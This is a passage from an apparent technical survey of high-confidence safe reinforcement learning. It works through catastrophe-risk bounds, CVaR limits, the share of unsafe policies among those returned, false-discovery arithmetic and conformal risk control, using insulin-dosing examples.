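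They also derive a tighter bound for steps with two outcomes, using the beta distribution. This bound treats every value of an unknown probability as equally likely in advance, so its 1 − δ is a degree of belief given the data, whereas the other bounds limit the share of misleading data sets. The table gives the records needed per pair with 4 actions and the example's other settings.

| States | Original formula | Two-outcome formula | Beta version |
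|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33 million | 18 million | 13 million |
| 1,000 | 903 million | 28 million | 22 million |

For large problems the reduction in N is enormous, but Wienhöft and colleagues call the numbers infeasible in practice. In their experiments they started from a small N, as others had, calculated the tolerance it implies under the original formula, and looked for the smaller N that gives the same tolerance under the new formulas. In the example with 25 states, the two-outcome formula reduces an N of 10 to 6. Across 1,000 repetitions on each of three problems, the smaller values led to improvements sooner, with about half the data on the grid. This is good evidence that learning is faster with a lower N on these problems, but it is little evidence about the guarantee, because a tolerance of 181 is meaningless at either N when the reward is at most 1.

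### Adding a limit on harm

SPIBB compares the new policy with the baseline on a single reward. A user may also want the new policy to do no more harm than the baseline, for example a calculator that improves overall blood sugar without adding dangerous lows. The theorem extends to this case fairly easily if the harm of each action in each state is known. The bound on the model's errors applies to every allowed policy and any such measure of harm, so the algorithm can restrict its search to policies whose estimated harm is no higher than the baseline's. Their true expected harm is then at most 4eV/(1 − γ) above the baseline's, where V is now the largest expected total harm, and the reward and harm comparisons hold together with the same probability 1 − δ. This requires as many records as before.

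Wienhöft and colleagues list a 2021 extension of safe policy improvement to several objectives, and others to environments the algorithm can only partly observe and to changing conditions. The 2026 work on robust probabilistic shielding adds a shield, a filter that rules out actions too likely to lead to harm.

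## From an average cost to the risk in one episode

Someone starting to use a new insulin calculator may want to know how likely the next day is to end in a dangerous low. The guarantee only limits an average over many days, and it holds for most data sets, not all. Getting from the guarantee to the risk on a single day therefore takes two steps, one to account for the variation between days and one to account for the chance that the guarantee fails.

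### A limit on catastrophes from a limit on the average

Let K be the lowest cost that counts as a catastrophe. If no episode has a negative cost, then

J(θ) ≥ K · Pr( c(H) ≥ K ),

because each catastrophic episode adds at least K to the average and every other episode adds at least 0. Dividing by K gives Markov's inequality, which also appeared in the proof of Hoeffding's bound. A safe policy has J(θ) ≤ d, so its chance of catastrophe in any one episode is at most

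q = d / K.

In the running example, a catastrophe costs 1, everything else costs 0 and d is 0.01, so q is 1%. (If good episodes could have negative costs, they could cancel out catastrophes in the average, and the bound would fail.)

The bound is less useful when the cost also measures minor harm. Suppose a mild low costs 1, a seizure costs 50, and the user sets d = 0.25 because the old calculator causes a mild low on one day in four. Then q is 0.25/50, or 0.5%. A new calculator that caused no mild lows but a seizure every 200 days would have the same average cost as the old one and would count as safe. A user who objects to that trade can add another constraint, with a cost of 1 for a seizure and 0 for anything else, and choose its threshold.

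### Both kinds of chance together

Now consider the first episode after the algorithm has run, as seen by someone who doesn't yet know which data set it will receive. Let x be the probability that the algorithm returns an unsafe policy, which is at most δ. A safe policy ends in catastrophe with probability at most q, and an unsafe one with probability at most 1. The total is at most

(1 − x)q + x = q + x(1 − q) ≤ q + δ(1 − q).

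In the running example this is 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99, or 5.95%. Most of it comes from δ, and even a threshold of zero would leave a bound of 5%. The guarantee alone doesn't imply a bound below 5.95%, because an algorithm that satisfies it could return a policy with a 1% failure rate for 95% of data sets and a policy that always fails for the other 5%.

This calculation treats No Solution Found as a safe result, so it also assumes that the baseline's catastrophe rate is at most q. The held-out safety test lets us drop that assumption. We write p for the baseline's catastrophe rate and suppose that the algorithm has already used D₁ to choose its candidate.

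If the candidate is safe, either the candidate or the baseline will run, and the chance of catastrophe is at most the larger of q and p. If the candidate is unsafe, it passes the test with probability at most δ, so the chance that the algorithm returns it and it then fails is at most δ. Otherwise the baseline runs, so the total is at most δ + (1 − δ)p. That figure is never below p, so in both cases the chance of catastrophe is at most

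the larger of q and δ + (1 − δ)p.

With p = 1% the result is again 5.95%, and with p = 3% it is 7.85%. If the baseline never fails, the result is 5%, because q no longer adds anything to δ. Any one candidate is either safe or unsafe, so only one of the two limits applies to it.

The details of a particular test can give a much tighter bound. Suppose the test approves a candidate only after it has run 299 episodes without a catastrophe. A candidate with probability r of catastrophe in each episode passes with probability (1 − r)^299, and its first real episode then ends in catastrophe with probability r. The product r(1 − r)^299 is largest at r = 1/300, where it is about 0.12%. So for any candidate, the chance that the test approves it and its first real episode ends in catastrophe is at most about 0.12%, compared with the 5% that follows from the guarantee. The chance is small because a candidate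 that is likely to pass the test must have a low rate of catastrophe. The 0.12% is a share of all data sets, including those for which the test rejects the candidate.

### Bad days repeat, a bad data set does not

The two kinds of chance differ once the policy runs for more than one episode. Each episode is a new draw, so a safe policy with a 1% failure rate has a 1% chance of failing in each one. The training data was drawn only once, and if that draw was bad, the policy is unsafe in every episode and on every device that runs it.

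Suppose the episodes are independent once the policy is fixed. A safe policy gets through N of them without a catastrophe with probability at least (1 − q)^N, and the policy is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The chance of at least one catastrophe in N episodes is therefore at most

1 − (1 − δ)(1 − q)^N.

For N = 1 this is the 5.95% from before. It rises to about 14% for 10 episodes and 65% for 100. Treating the 5.95% as an independent risk each day, as if a new data set were drawn every day, would give 99.8% for 100 episodes.

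Treating the risk as fresh also hides how the harm is distributed. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a new policy for one episode, in the worst case the guarantee allows. If every hospital collects its own data and trains its own policy, the number of catastrophes will probably be close to 60. If they all use one policy trained on one data set, there is a 95% chance of about 10 catastrophes and a 5% chance of 1,000. The expected number is 59.5 in both cases. An insurer could cover the hospitals with separate data sets fairly cheaply, but pooling doesn't help with a risk that all the hospitals share.

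On the other hand, users can discover a shared fault. A policy that fails in 40% of episodes has only a 0.6% chance of getting through its first ten without a failure, so a cautious user who starts small will usually catch it. A policy that fails 1.5% of the time could go unnoticed for months, but it does only slightly more harm than the user agreed to. Watching the first episodes therefore reduces the risk from a bad data set, but not the 1% risk of failure under a safe policy. This works only if the rollout is gradual, because if a million people switch to the policy on the same day, they discover the fault only after a million episodes.

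The formula also assumes that episodes are independent, which would fail if a heatwave or a faulty batch of glucose sensors affected many patients at once. Without independence, the bound becomes δ + (1 − δ)Nq, which is 14.5% for 10 episodes and too large to give any limit for 100.

### What a lower risk costs in data

The number of failure-free episodes needed grows with the logarithm of 1/δ but in proportion to 1/d, so reducing δ takes far fewer extra episodes than reducing d by the same factor. The table applies the test with no failures to four pairs of δ and d. It also gives the combined bound for the next episode, which holds whether the policy passes or an equally safe baseline stays in place.

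| d | δ | Clean episodes needed | Bound for the next episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 299 | 5.95% |
| 1% | one in a million | 1,375 | 1.0% |
| one in a million | 5% | 3.0 million | 5.0% |
| one in a million | one in a million | 13.8 million | two in a million |

Starting from the first row, lowering δ to bring the bound down to 1.0% takes about 1,100 more episodes. Lowering d instead takes 3 million episodes and leaves the bound at 5.0%.

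A δ of 0.05 is therefore a poor choice for a user who cares mainly about the next episode. With m clean episodes, the bound is lowest when δ is about 1/m. For 299 episodes, that gives δ = 0.33% and d = 1.9%, which lowers the bound from 5.95% to 2.2% without more data, provided the user chooses δ and d in advance.

For a long deployment, d matters more. Suppose a user wants at most a 5% chance of any catastrophe in the next 100 episodes. If δ is 1%, which is close to minimizing the number of test episodes, d has to be about 0.04%, and the test requires about 11,200 episodes without a catastrophe. That is about 112 test episodes for every episode of real use, and the ratio stays about the same for longer deployments.

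The last row of the table shows why tests alone can't establish very low risks. If an episode is a day of insulin dosing, 1,000 volunteers would need 38 years to complete 13.8 million episodes, and none could include a catastrophe. This assumes that the volunteers use the new policy itself and that the test is the exact one for zero failures. With Hoeffding's margin, the test would require about 7 trillion episodes.

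### A probability inside the constraint

Some guarantees limit the probability of a bad event, which equals the average cost when the event has a cost of 1 and anything else has a cost of 0. The tumour example from Thomas and colleagues limits the classifier's rate of missed malignant tumours to 0.1%. At δ = 0.05, the combined bound for one patient is about 5.1%, about fifty times that limit.

A limit of this kind has to specify which cases it covers. Suppose 1% of the tumours that a hospital examines are malignant. A limit of 0.1% over all tumours would let the classifier miss one malignant tumour in ten, while the same limit over malignant tumours alone would let it miss one in 1,000. Testing the stricter limit takes far more data, because only malignant cases count. The test would need 2,995 of them without a miss, which means examining about 300,000 tumours.

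*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) uses the same two-layer form for robot controllers. The goal is an (ε, δ)-solution, a controller for which, with confidence at least 1 − δ, the probability of breaking its specification in a scenario is at most ε. A scenario consists of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. The specification requires the controller never to violate a safety limit during the episode and to reach a stated minimum total reward. Any violation counts as a failure of the whole episode, however well the controller behaves the rest of the time.

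Curcio and colleagues' algorithm first trains a controller on a small set of scenarios, then tests it on randomly drawn new ones. If the controller fails on any of these, the algorithm adds the failed scenarios to the training set and repeats both steps. With ε and δ both at 1%, the exact zero-failure test requires 459 scenarios in a row without a failure, and they report that their controllers passed well over 1,000.

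Curcio and colleagues applied the safety part of the test to 25 published controllers that other researchers had trained with standard methods for four simulated walking robots, and only 6 passed. Their own controllers passed for all four robots, with competitive reported rewards. For the humanoid robot, the verified minimum reward was 12,240, above the averages they list for other methods. This comparison gives the other methods an advantage, because a minimum that holds in at least 99% of scenarios is a stronger claim than an average.

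Curcio and colleagues also write that the humanoid never falls, whatever its initial state. Their certificate is weaker, since it allows a fall in one scenario out of 100. The combined bound on the risk of a fall in the next scenario is 1.99%, and it applies only in the simulator. They leave transfer to physical robots for future work.

The proof also has a gap. The algorithm may test many controllers at the same δ before one passes, but the proof considers only the test that the final controller passed. At δ = 0.01, there could be close to a 10% chance that at least one of ten bad controllers passes by luck. This probably matters little in practice because the runs without a failure are long. A controller that fails in 1% of scenarios has a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 in a row, so even with 200 attempts the total chance of a lucky pass would stay below 1%.

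Requiring a policy to be safe with high probability at each moment is weaker than requiring it to be safe with high probability for a whole episode. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) considers systems such as a drone in gusty wind, which must stay inside a safe region while a learning algorithm tries out new controls. The paper requires a safety level of at least 1 − ε, and a separate confidence level covers errors in what the algorithm has learned from the data. It defines the safety level as the lowest probability, over all moments of the flight, of being inside the region at that moment. Suppose a flight has ten moments, and the drone is always outside the region at exactly one of them, each equally likely. The drone is then inside with probability 90% at any given moment, so the safety level is 90%, although every flight leaves the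 region. Someone who wants to know the risk of the whole flight needs a constraint on the whole flight, such as the one that Curcio and colleagues use.

### The average of the worst episodes

The probability of failure doesn't reflect how bad each failure is. When some failures are much worse than others, a user can instead limit the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. At a level of 10%, CVaR is the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. Here it covers episodes of a single policy, whereas Laroche and colleagues calculated it across training runs.

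*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a budget of 25 per episode. A policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other 10. Its average cost is 10, well within the budget, but its CVaR is 100. The paper calls a policy tail-safe if its CVaR is also within the budget.

For non-negative costs, a limit d on the CVaR at level α gives a sharper version of Markov's inequality. Suppose an episode costs K or more with probability r, where K is above d. If r were α or more, the CVaR, which is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, would be at least K and so exceed the limit. So r is below α, and the episodes that cost K or more make up a fraction r/α of the worst ones. The CVaR is then at least rK/α, so r is at most αd/K. With a limit of 25 and a catastrophe that costs 100, limiting the average cost allows catastrophes in up to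 25% of episodes, whereas limiting the CVaR at level 10% allows them in up to 2.5%.

When every cost is 0 or 1, a CVaR limit adds nothing to a limit on the average cost. If 1% of episodes have a catastrophe, then a tenth of the worst 10% of episodes have one, so the CVaR is 0.1. Limiting the CVaR to 0.1 is therefore the same as limiting the catastrophe rate to 1%.

Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail for five standard safe-learning algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest-cost episodes to get the CVaR, which was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget of 25. The average cost over all episodes stayed within the budget in only one of the nine combinations of algorithm and task. In that case, constrained policy optimisation had an average cost of 19 and a CVaR of 139, so the worst tenth of its episodes accounted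 for almost three-quarters of all the cost. It also barely did the task, with a reward of 2.9 where the best algorithms earned over 25. The measurements come from one to four training runs each, without confidence bounds.

The safety test can handle a limit on CVaR with a small change to the cost. A formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev implies that, for any fixed number η,

CVaR ≤ η + E[ max(0, c(H) − η) ] / α.

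The right side is an ordinary average of a modified cost, in which each episode counts as η plus its excess over η divided by α. If the user fixes η before looking at the safety data, a valid upper bound on this average is also valid for the CVaR, and the proof of the guarantee still holds. But the modified cost has a wider range. With α = 0.1 and η = 0, the range is ten times as wide, and so is Hoeffding's margin. In the earlier example with 800 safety records and costs between 0 and 1, the margin would grow from 0.043 to 0.43, and reducing it to 0.043 again would take 100 times as many records.

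*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) also bounds the probability that the cost of a single episode exceeds the threshold. Its bound assumes that the tail of the cost follows a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard family of curves for extreme values, whereas the αd/K bound needs no such assumption. A user who relies on the Pareto form has to justify it with data on extreme episodes, which are the rarest in the records.

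A tail constraint can also be impossible to meet. On one of the navigation tasks, Tetteh and Fleming tried four ways of tightening the constraint, some of which targeted the tail directly. The reward fell towards zero while the CVaR stayed above about 130. In simulated walking and running tasks, several methods brought the tail within budget and kept a high reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tasks differ in whether a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. An algorithm with a safety test that could choose only among the policies from that navigation task should nearly always return No Solution Found, however much data it had.

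### Bounding the whole distribution from old records

All of this is harder when the records come from another policy. In *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021) solve this by bounding the whole distribution of returns, where a return is an episode's total reward. For any level v, the probability that the new policy's return is at most v is the average of a quantity that is 1 when the return is at most v and 0 otherwise. Importance weights can therefore estimate this probability in the same way as an average cost.

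Their method calculates a confidence interval for this probability at several chosen levels of v, dividing δ among them. Between these levels, it uses the fact that the probability never falls as v rises. This gives a band that contains the entire true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. To bound a tail average, the method finds the worst distribution that fits inside the band. The same band gives bounds on the average, median, variance and CVaR that all hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the user can look at all of them without correcting for multiple tests.

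Chandak and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, a recommendation problem and a grid world. Its bound on the average was competitive with the specialised bound from 2015. Their CVaR is the average of the lowest returns, because low returns are the bad outcomes. Bounds on the variance and the CVaR needed more data than the bound on the median, because the variance and the CVaR depend on rare returns.

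Importance weighting still has the same weaknesses. If the records don't include the rare dangerous action, the estimated chance of a very bad episode is zero, so the user should again put a lower bound on the probability of a good episode. Long episodes also still make the estimates very noisy.

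## How often a returned policy is unsafe

The bounds on the next episode are averages over every data set the algorithm might receive, including those for which it returns No Solution Found. A user who has a returned policy knows that it passed the safety test, and needs the probability that such a policy is unsafe. That probability can be much larger than δ, because every No Solution Found counts as a success under the guarantee.

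### Counting only the returned policies

Suppose 1,000 teams each collect a data set, choose a candidate policy and run the safety test with δ = 0.05. For 900 teams, the candidate's expected cost is just above the threshold, so it is unsafe and has a 5% chance of passing. The other 100 candidates are safe, but their teams have too little data to show it reliably, so only 30% pass. On average, 45 unsafe and 30 safe candidates pass, and 925 teams keep their baseline.

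Only 4.5% of the teams get an unsafe policy, so the guarantee holds. But 45 of the 75 teams that get a new policy, or 60%, get an unsafe one.

In general, let u be the share of candidates that are unsafe, r the chance that a safe candidate passes, and s the chance that an unsafe one passes, which is at most δ. The share of returned policies that are unsafe is

us / ( us + (1 − u)r ).

The denominator is the return rate, the probability that the algorithm returns a policy. If half of 1,000 candidates are unsafe, and unsafe candidates pass 5% of the time and safe ones 80%, then 25 unsafe and 400 safe candidates pass, so about 6% of the returned policies are unsafe. That is a tenth of the share in the other example, although δ is 0.05 in both.

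The numerator is the probability that the algorithm returns an unsafe policy, which the guarantee limits to δ. The share can therefore never exceed

δ / return rate,

whatever u, r and s are. With δ = 0.05 and a return rate of 50%, at most 10% of the returned policies are unsafe. If the return rate is 5% or lower, all of them could be.

### When every candidate is unsafe

A user may set a threshold that no available policy can meet, in which case every policy that passes the test is unsafe. If 1,000 teams ran the algorithm this way with δ = 0.05, up to 50 of them on average would get a policy, all of them unsafe, and the algorithm's guarantee would still hold.

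A stronger guarantee, that at most 5% of returned policies are unsafe whatever the source of the data, can be met only by an algorithm that never returns a policy. Consider the test that approves a policy after 299 clean episodes, applied in an environment where every policy ends in catastrophe 2% of the time. A few candidates will still pass by luck, and all of them are unsafe. To meet the guarantee in that environment, the algorithm would have to reject candidates with perfect records. Because a perfect record doesn't identify the environment it came from, the algorithm would have to reject such candidates everywhere. The same argument applies to records of any length, so a limit on the unsafe share of returned policies requires some assumption about how common safe candidates are.

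### How far over the threshold the unsafe ones are

An unsafe candidate has a 5% chance of passing only if it is barely unsafe and the test's error rate at the safety threshold is the full 5% allowed. In the 299-episode test with d = 0.01, suppose 90% of candidates cause a catastrophe in 1.1% of episodes and the other 10% do so in 0.5%. The unsafe ones pass 3.7% of the time and the safe ones 22% of the time, so about 60% of the approved policies are unsafe, though they fail only a tenth more often than the user agreed to. If the unsafe candidates failed in 2% of episodes instead, they would make up about 9% of the approved policies.

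With Hoeffding's bound, unsafe candidates pass by luck even less often. With 800 safety records, a threshold of 0.1 and costs of 0 or 1, a candidate exactly at the threshold passes less than once in 100,000 times, although δ allows 5%. If 90% of candidates were at the threshold and the rest had an expected cost of 0.05, fewer than 1 in 10,000 returned policies would be unsafe. A high share of unsafe policies among those returned is therefore mainly a problem for tests whose real error rate is close to δ, such as the t-test.

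### Reading the published curves

Thomas and colleagues plotted their classifiers' return rate and failure rate against the amount of training data, in separate panels. Both rates are shares of all trials, so dividing the failure rate by the return rate at the same amount of data gives the share of returned solutions that are unsafe.

The division matters most at the left edge of such plots, where data are scarce. The table shows an example calculated with δ = 0.05 and estimates that follow a bell curve. Half of the candidates are barely unsafe, and the other half have an expected cost a tenth of a standard deviation below the threshold.

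| Safety records | Return rate | Failure rate, all trials | Unsafe share of returned policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9% | 2.5% | 28% |
| 100 | 15% | 2.5% | 16% |
| 400 | 34% | 2.5% | 7% |
| 1,600 | 52% | 2.5% | 5% |

A plot of the failure rate would show a flat line at half the permitted level. With very little data, safe candidates pass the test hardly more often than unsafe ones, so the unsafe share of returned policies approaches u, the unsafe share of candidates. It falls as data accumulate. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proves, for a Seldonian fairness algorithm, that the probability of returning a solution tends to 1 as the data grow, provided a fair solution exists and some technical conditions hold. The upper bound on the unsafe share of returned policies, δ divided by the return rate, then tends to δ.

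When the algorithm rarely returns a new policy, there is also little evidence about how often those policies are unsafe. The insulin experiment had no failures in 200 trials, but if the algorithm returned a new policy in only 10 of them at some small amount of data, the evidence there is 0 failures in 10. At 95% confidence, the share of returned policies that are unsafe could then be as high as 26%.

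Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023), in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*, report both rates for an algorithm that compresses personal data so that later predictions from it treat groups similarly. With δ = 0.1, its failure rate stayed at or below 10%, and it nearly always returned a solution except at the smallest size of one data set. They ran ten trials per size. If only five of those ten had returned a solution, five clean results would be compatible with an unsafe share of up to 45%. (These runs also used adjusted limits for which Luo and colleagues no longer claim the formal guarantee.)

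*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* reports 30 trials in which every candidate passed the safety test and none was unsafe. Because every candidate passed, the share of runs that return an unsafe policy equals the share of returned policies that are unsafe. With no unsafe policies in 30 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on that share is 9.5%, just below the paper's δ of 0.1.

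The wording in several papers invites the mistaken reading that a returned policy is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Luo and colleagues write that any model their algorithm learns is fair with probability at least 1 − δ. *Conformal Policy Control* describes the guarantee as a high-probability certificate for whichever solution the algorithm returns. Both statements are true only if No Solution Found counts as a solution. The proof in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* correctly bounds the probability that a candidate is both unsafe and approved, but its further claim that the candidate itself is safe with probability at least 1 − δ doesn't follow. If the algorithm proposed only unsafe candidates, the probability that the candidate is safe would be zero and the theorem would still hold.

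### False findings in science

Medical researchers have argued about the same arithmetic for two decades. A significance test at the 5% level limits how often a study of a non-existent effect finds one, but journal readers want to know what fraction of reported effects are real. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* describes an almost universal failure in biomedical papers to recognize what determines that fraction.

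Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, calculated how often a significant finding is true from the ratio of true to false hypotheses in a field, the power of the studies (their chance of detecting a real effect) and the significance level. The same formula applies to returned policies if safe candidates replace true hypotheses, r replaces power and s replaces the significance level. In his example, a team tests 100,000 gene variants for a link to schizophrenia, and ten of them really have one. With 60% power and a 5% significance level, a significant result is true about 12 times in 10,000. He also describes a "null field", where there is nothing to discover and every finding is false. Similarly, if no policy can meet the safety threshold, every returned policy is unsafe. He concludes that small studies produce less reliable findings because they have less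 power, and for the same reason returned policies are least reliable when data are scarce.

Goodman and Greenland (2007) replied that Ioannidis's argument was partly circular, because the only kinds of study that reached even odds of being right were those he had given even odds or better at the start. They also objected that his calculation considered only whether a result was significant, not how strong the evidence was. Ioannidis (2007) answered that his equations work for any significance level and that the two sides' methods and results were practically identical.

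An approved policy whose bound is far below the threshold is much less likely to have passed by luck than one that barely qualified. Approval is yes or no and doesn't show this difference, so it helps to look at the bound too.

Another objection concerns the division of hypotheses into true and false, which *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* describes as part of Ioannidis's model. Dividing policies into safe and unsafe also ignores differences of degree, in this case in expected cost, so the share of unsafe policies doesn't measure how much harm they do.

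Ioannidis had to assume how many hypotheses were true. Schimmack and Bartoš (2023), in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, avoided this by calculating the largest share of false findings that the data allow. They used a formula by Sorić, which in the terms used here is

largest unsafe share = (1 − return rate) / return rate × δ / (1 − δ).

For a given return rate, the share of returned policies that are unsafe is largest when every safe candidate passes. All the rejected candidates are then unsafe, which implies the largest number of unsafe candidates and so the most that pass by chance. In the two examples with 1,000 teams, the return rates of 7.5% and 42.5% give worst-case shares of 65% and 7%, close to the true shares of 60% and 6%.

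Schimmack and Bartoš collected nearly 20,000 p-values from abstracts of clinical trials in five medical journals. Because journals prefer to publish significant results, Schimmack and Bartoš corrected for that selection and estimated that 30% of all tests had been significant. From this they estimated that at most about 13% of the significant results were false, with a 95% interval from 8% to 21%. This contradicts the claim that most findings are false, though only for leading journals. The share of policies returned by a safe-learning algorithm that are unsafe would depend just as much on where people use the algorithm.

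### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is for researchers to report the return rate beside every failure rate, and to divide the failure rate by the return rate to get the share of returned policies that are unsafe. A user with one data set can't estimate these rates from a single run. An organisation that has run the algorithm on hundreds of similar problems can estimate its return rate, and can then use Sorić's formula to calculate an upper limit on that share without knowing u.

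The other remedies change the algorithm or its settings. The table shows some of them applied to the example in which 60% of returned policies are unsafe, again assuming the estimates follow a bell curve.

| Setting | Return rate | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 5%, 90% of candidates unsafe | 7.5% | 60% |
| Better candidate selection, 50% unsafe | 17.5% | 14% |
| Ten times the safety data | 14% | 32% |
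| δ = 0.1% | 0.3% | 27% |
| δ = 0.1% and ten times the safety data | 7% | 1.3% |

More safety data alone can't bring the share of returned policies that are unsafe below 31% here, since barely unsafe candidates still pass 5% of the time. A smaller δ alone makes the algorithm almost useless, but combining it with more safety data works well.

Better candidate selection also either leaves fewer records for the safety test or gives up some performance by aiming further below the threshold. One improvement has very little downside. When the algorithm of Thomas and colleagues predicts that no candidate will pass, it tests the one closest to passing. It could instead skip the test and return No Solution Found. This would remove many unsafe candidates that might otherwise pass by chance, along with a few safe ones that the algorithm had wrongly predicted would fail, based on the candidate data.

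A second safety test on new data works like replication in science, which raises the share of findings that are true (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007). In the example, repeating the same test would lower the unsafe share from 60% to 20%, but only about 1% of the teams would get a new policy. If the second data set were large enough for the test to approve 80% of safe candidates, the unsafe share would instead fall to 9%.

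An organisation with many candidates to judge can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of mistakes among its approvals. The usual procedure was published by Benjamini and Hochberg in 1995. For each of N candidates, the organisation calculates the smallest δ at which the candidate would pass. It sorts these values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most kq/N, where q is the highest expected share of mistakes it will accept. It then approves the candidates with the k smallest values. If the tests are independent, the expected share of mistakes is at most q.

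In the example with half of 1,000 candidates unsafe, setting q = 5% would reduce approvals from 425 to roughly 325, and unsafe approvals from 25 to about 8. Where 90% of candidates were unsafe and the tests weak, the procedure would approve almost nothing. It doesn't help a user with a single candidate. The false discovery rate counts the share of mistakes as zero when there are no approvals, so for one candidate it equals the probability of returning an unsafe policy, which the Seldonian guarantee already limits.

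### Bounds that allow for the selection

Statisticians have separate methods for inference about a quantity that was selected using the same data. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) distinguishes two properties of confidence intervals in this setting. An interval with unconditional coverage contains the true value for a share 1 − δ of all data sets. An interval with conditional coverage does so for that share of the data sets that lead to a given selection. Conditional coverage implies unconditional coverage, but not the reverse.

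The review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) describes two ways to get conditional coverage. One of them, full conditional inference, computes how probable the data would be among only those data sets that produce the same selection, so it doesn't use any information twice. Suppose a test approves a policy when its estimated cost is at least 1.645 standard errors below the threshold, and the estimate is 3 standard errors below. The ordinary 95% upper bound is then 1.36 standard errors below the threshold, but the conditional bound is only 0.5 below. If the estimate is 2 standard errors below, the policy still passes, but the conditional bound is about 6.5 standard errors above the threshold, which makes it practically useless.

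The conditional bound is below the threshold only if the estimate is at least 2.81 standard errors below the threshold. Requiring this is the same as running the original test with δ = 0.25%, which is 0.05 squared. The policies that pass this stricter test are again a selected group.

Sample splitting is simpler. The user sets aside a third part of the data, separate from the parts used to choose and approve the policy, and computes a bound from it after approval. If this part contains 100 episodes and no catastrophes, the upper bound on the probability of catastrophe is about 3%. Such bounds are correct for at least 95% of approved policies. But if the user then discards every policy whose new bound is too high, the 95% guarantee no longer applies to the remaining policies, because they were selected using those same bounds.

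A related problem occurs in conformal prediction, a method that gives a range for a single new outcome, such as one patient's response to a drug. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that ranges that are right 95% of the time on average may be right far less often for the cases a researcher picks out as interesting. It corrects for this by calibrating the range only on past cases that remain comparable to the new one after selection. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) obtains exact guarantees for selected cases in a similar way. An organisation could imitate this by measuring the true performance of policies its algorithm returned in the past and judging a new policy by that record. It would need many past runs on similar problems, and enough use of each policy to determine its performance.

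### The designer's answer

A designer can reply that the rate over all data sets is the right one for choosing an algorithm, because the designer has to choose before any data exist and wants to limit the harm that choice will cause. Of the 1,000 teams in the first example, 45 get an unsafe policy. With ten times the safety data, 45 still do, and the unsafe share of returned policies falls from 60% to 32% only because more safe policies pass. The extra data would therefore not reduce the harm to patients from unsafe policies.

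This is a good reason to design algorithms around the unconditional rate, but it doesn't help the patient who has just received a new calculator. The patient knows that the algorithm returned something, which the designer didn't know when choosing δ. If most policies returned in such circumstances are unsafe, it makes sense to collect more data before switching. The designer should also care about what the 75 new policies achieve, since 30 improvements may not justify 45 policies that are slightly too dangerous. The guarantee doesn't cover that tradeoff, which is left to f, the measure of an algorithm's quality.

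The designer's answer also depends on the baseline being acceptable, because the other 925 teams keep theirs. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes experiments in which a program competes with two edited versions of itself for selection. In 25 of 432 contests, none of the three passed all 24 tests. Keeping the current program in those contests left an unsafe program in 14 and a program with some other error in 11. Going back to the original program gave a correct one every time. The 14 unsafe cases came from only three lines of descent, which makes them weaker evidence than 14 independent failures. Even so, counting the 25 refusals to accept an edited version as successes would have missed all of these faults.

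## One average over both layers: conformal risk control

The Seldonian guarantee uses δ to limit the risk of unlucky training data and d to limit the average cost of an episode. Conformal risk control uses a single number, α, and requires that

E_{D,H}[ c(H) | H from running a(D) ] ≤ α.

The expectation is taken over both the data set and the next case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* points out. An unlucky data set can therefore lead to a bad policy without violating the guarantee, as long as luckier data sets keep the average loss within the bound.

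### Choosing a setting from past cases

The method generalises conformal prediction. Suppose a program predicts a patient's blood sugar two hours after a meal and reports a range that extends λ on either side of the prediction. A larger λ makes the range more likely to contain the true value. The user wants the true value to fall outside the range at most 10% of the time, so α = 0.1. The calibration data are records of 1,000 past meals that were not used to build the program.

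For each λ, the user counts the misses, the meals whose true value fell outside the range. The user then adds one imaginary miss and picks the smallest λ for which

(misses + 1) / 1,001 ≤ 0.1.

This allows up to 99 misses in the 1,000 records. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, extends the rule to any loss between 0 and B that never increases as λ grows. An example is the share of a patient's illnesses that a diagnostic program leaves off its list, where a larger λ means a longer list. The rule becomes

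( L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B ) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The proof assumes that the n + 1 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Someone who also knew the new case's loss could pick the smallest setting, λ′, at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. This λ′ doesn't depend on which case is the new one, and every case is equally likely to be the new one, so the new case's expected loss at λ′ is that average, which is at most α. The real user doesn't know the new case's loss and counts it as B, the worst possible, so the user's λ is at least as large as λ′. Since a larger λ can't increase the loss, the expected loss at λ is also at most α.

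Conformal risk control keeps the expected loss close to the limit α. According to *ReCIRC* (2026), under mild conditions the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), which is 9.8% in the example. A safety test with Hoeffding's margin and δ = 0.05 would allow only 61 misses in the same 1,000 records, partly because Hoeffding's margin is wide and partly because the test's guarantee is stronger.

### What the average leaves open

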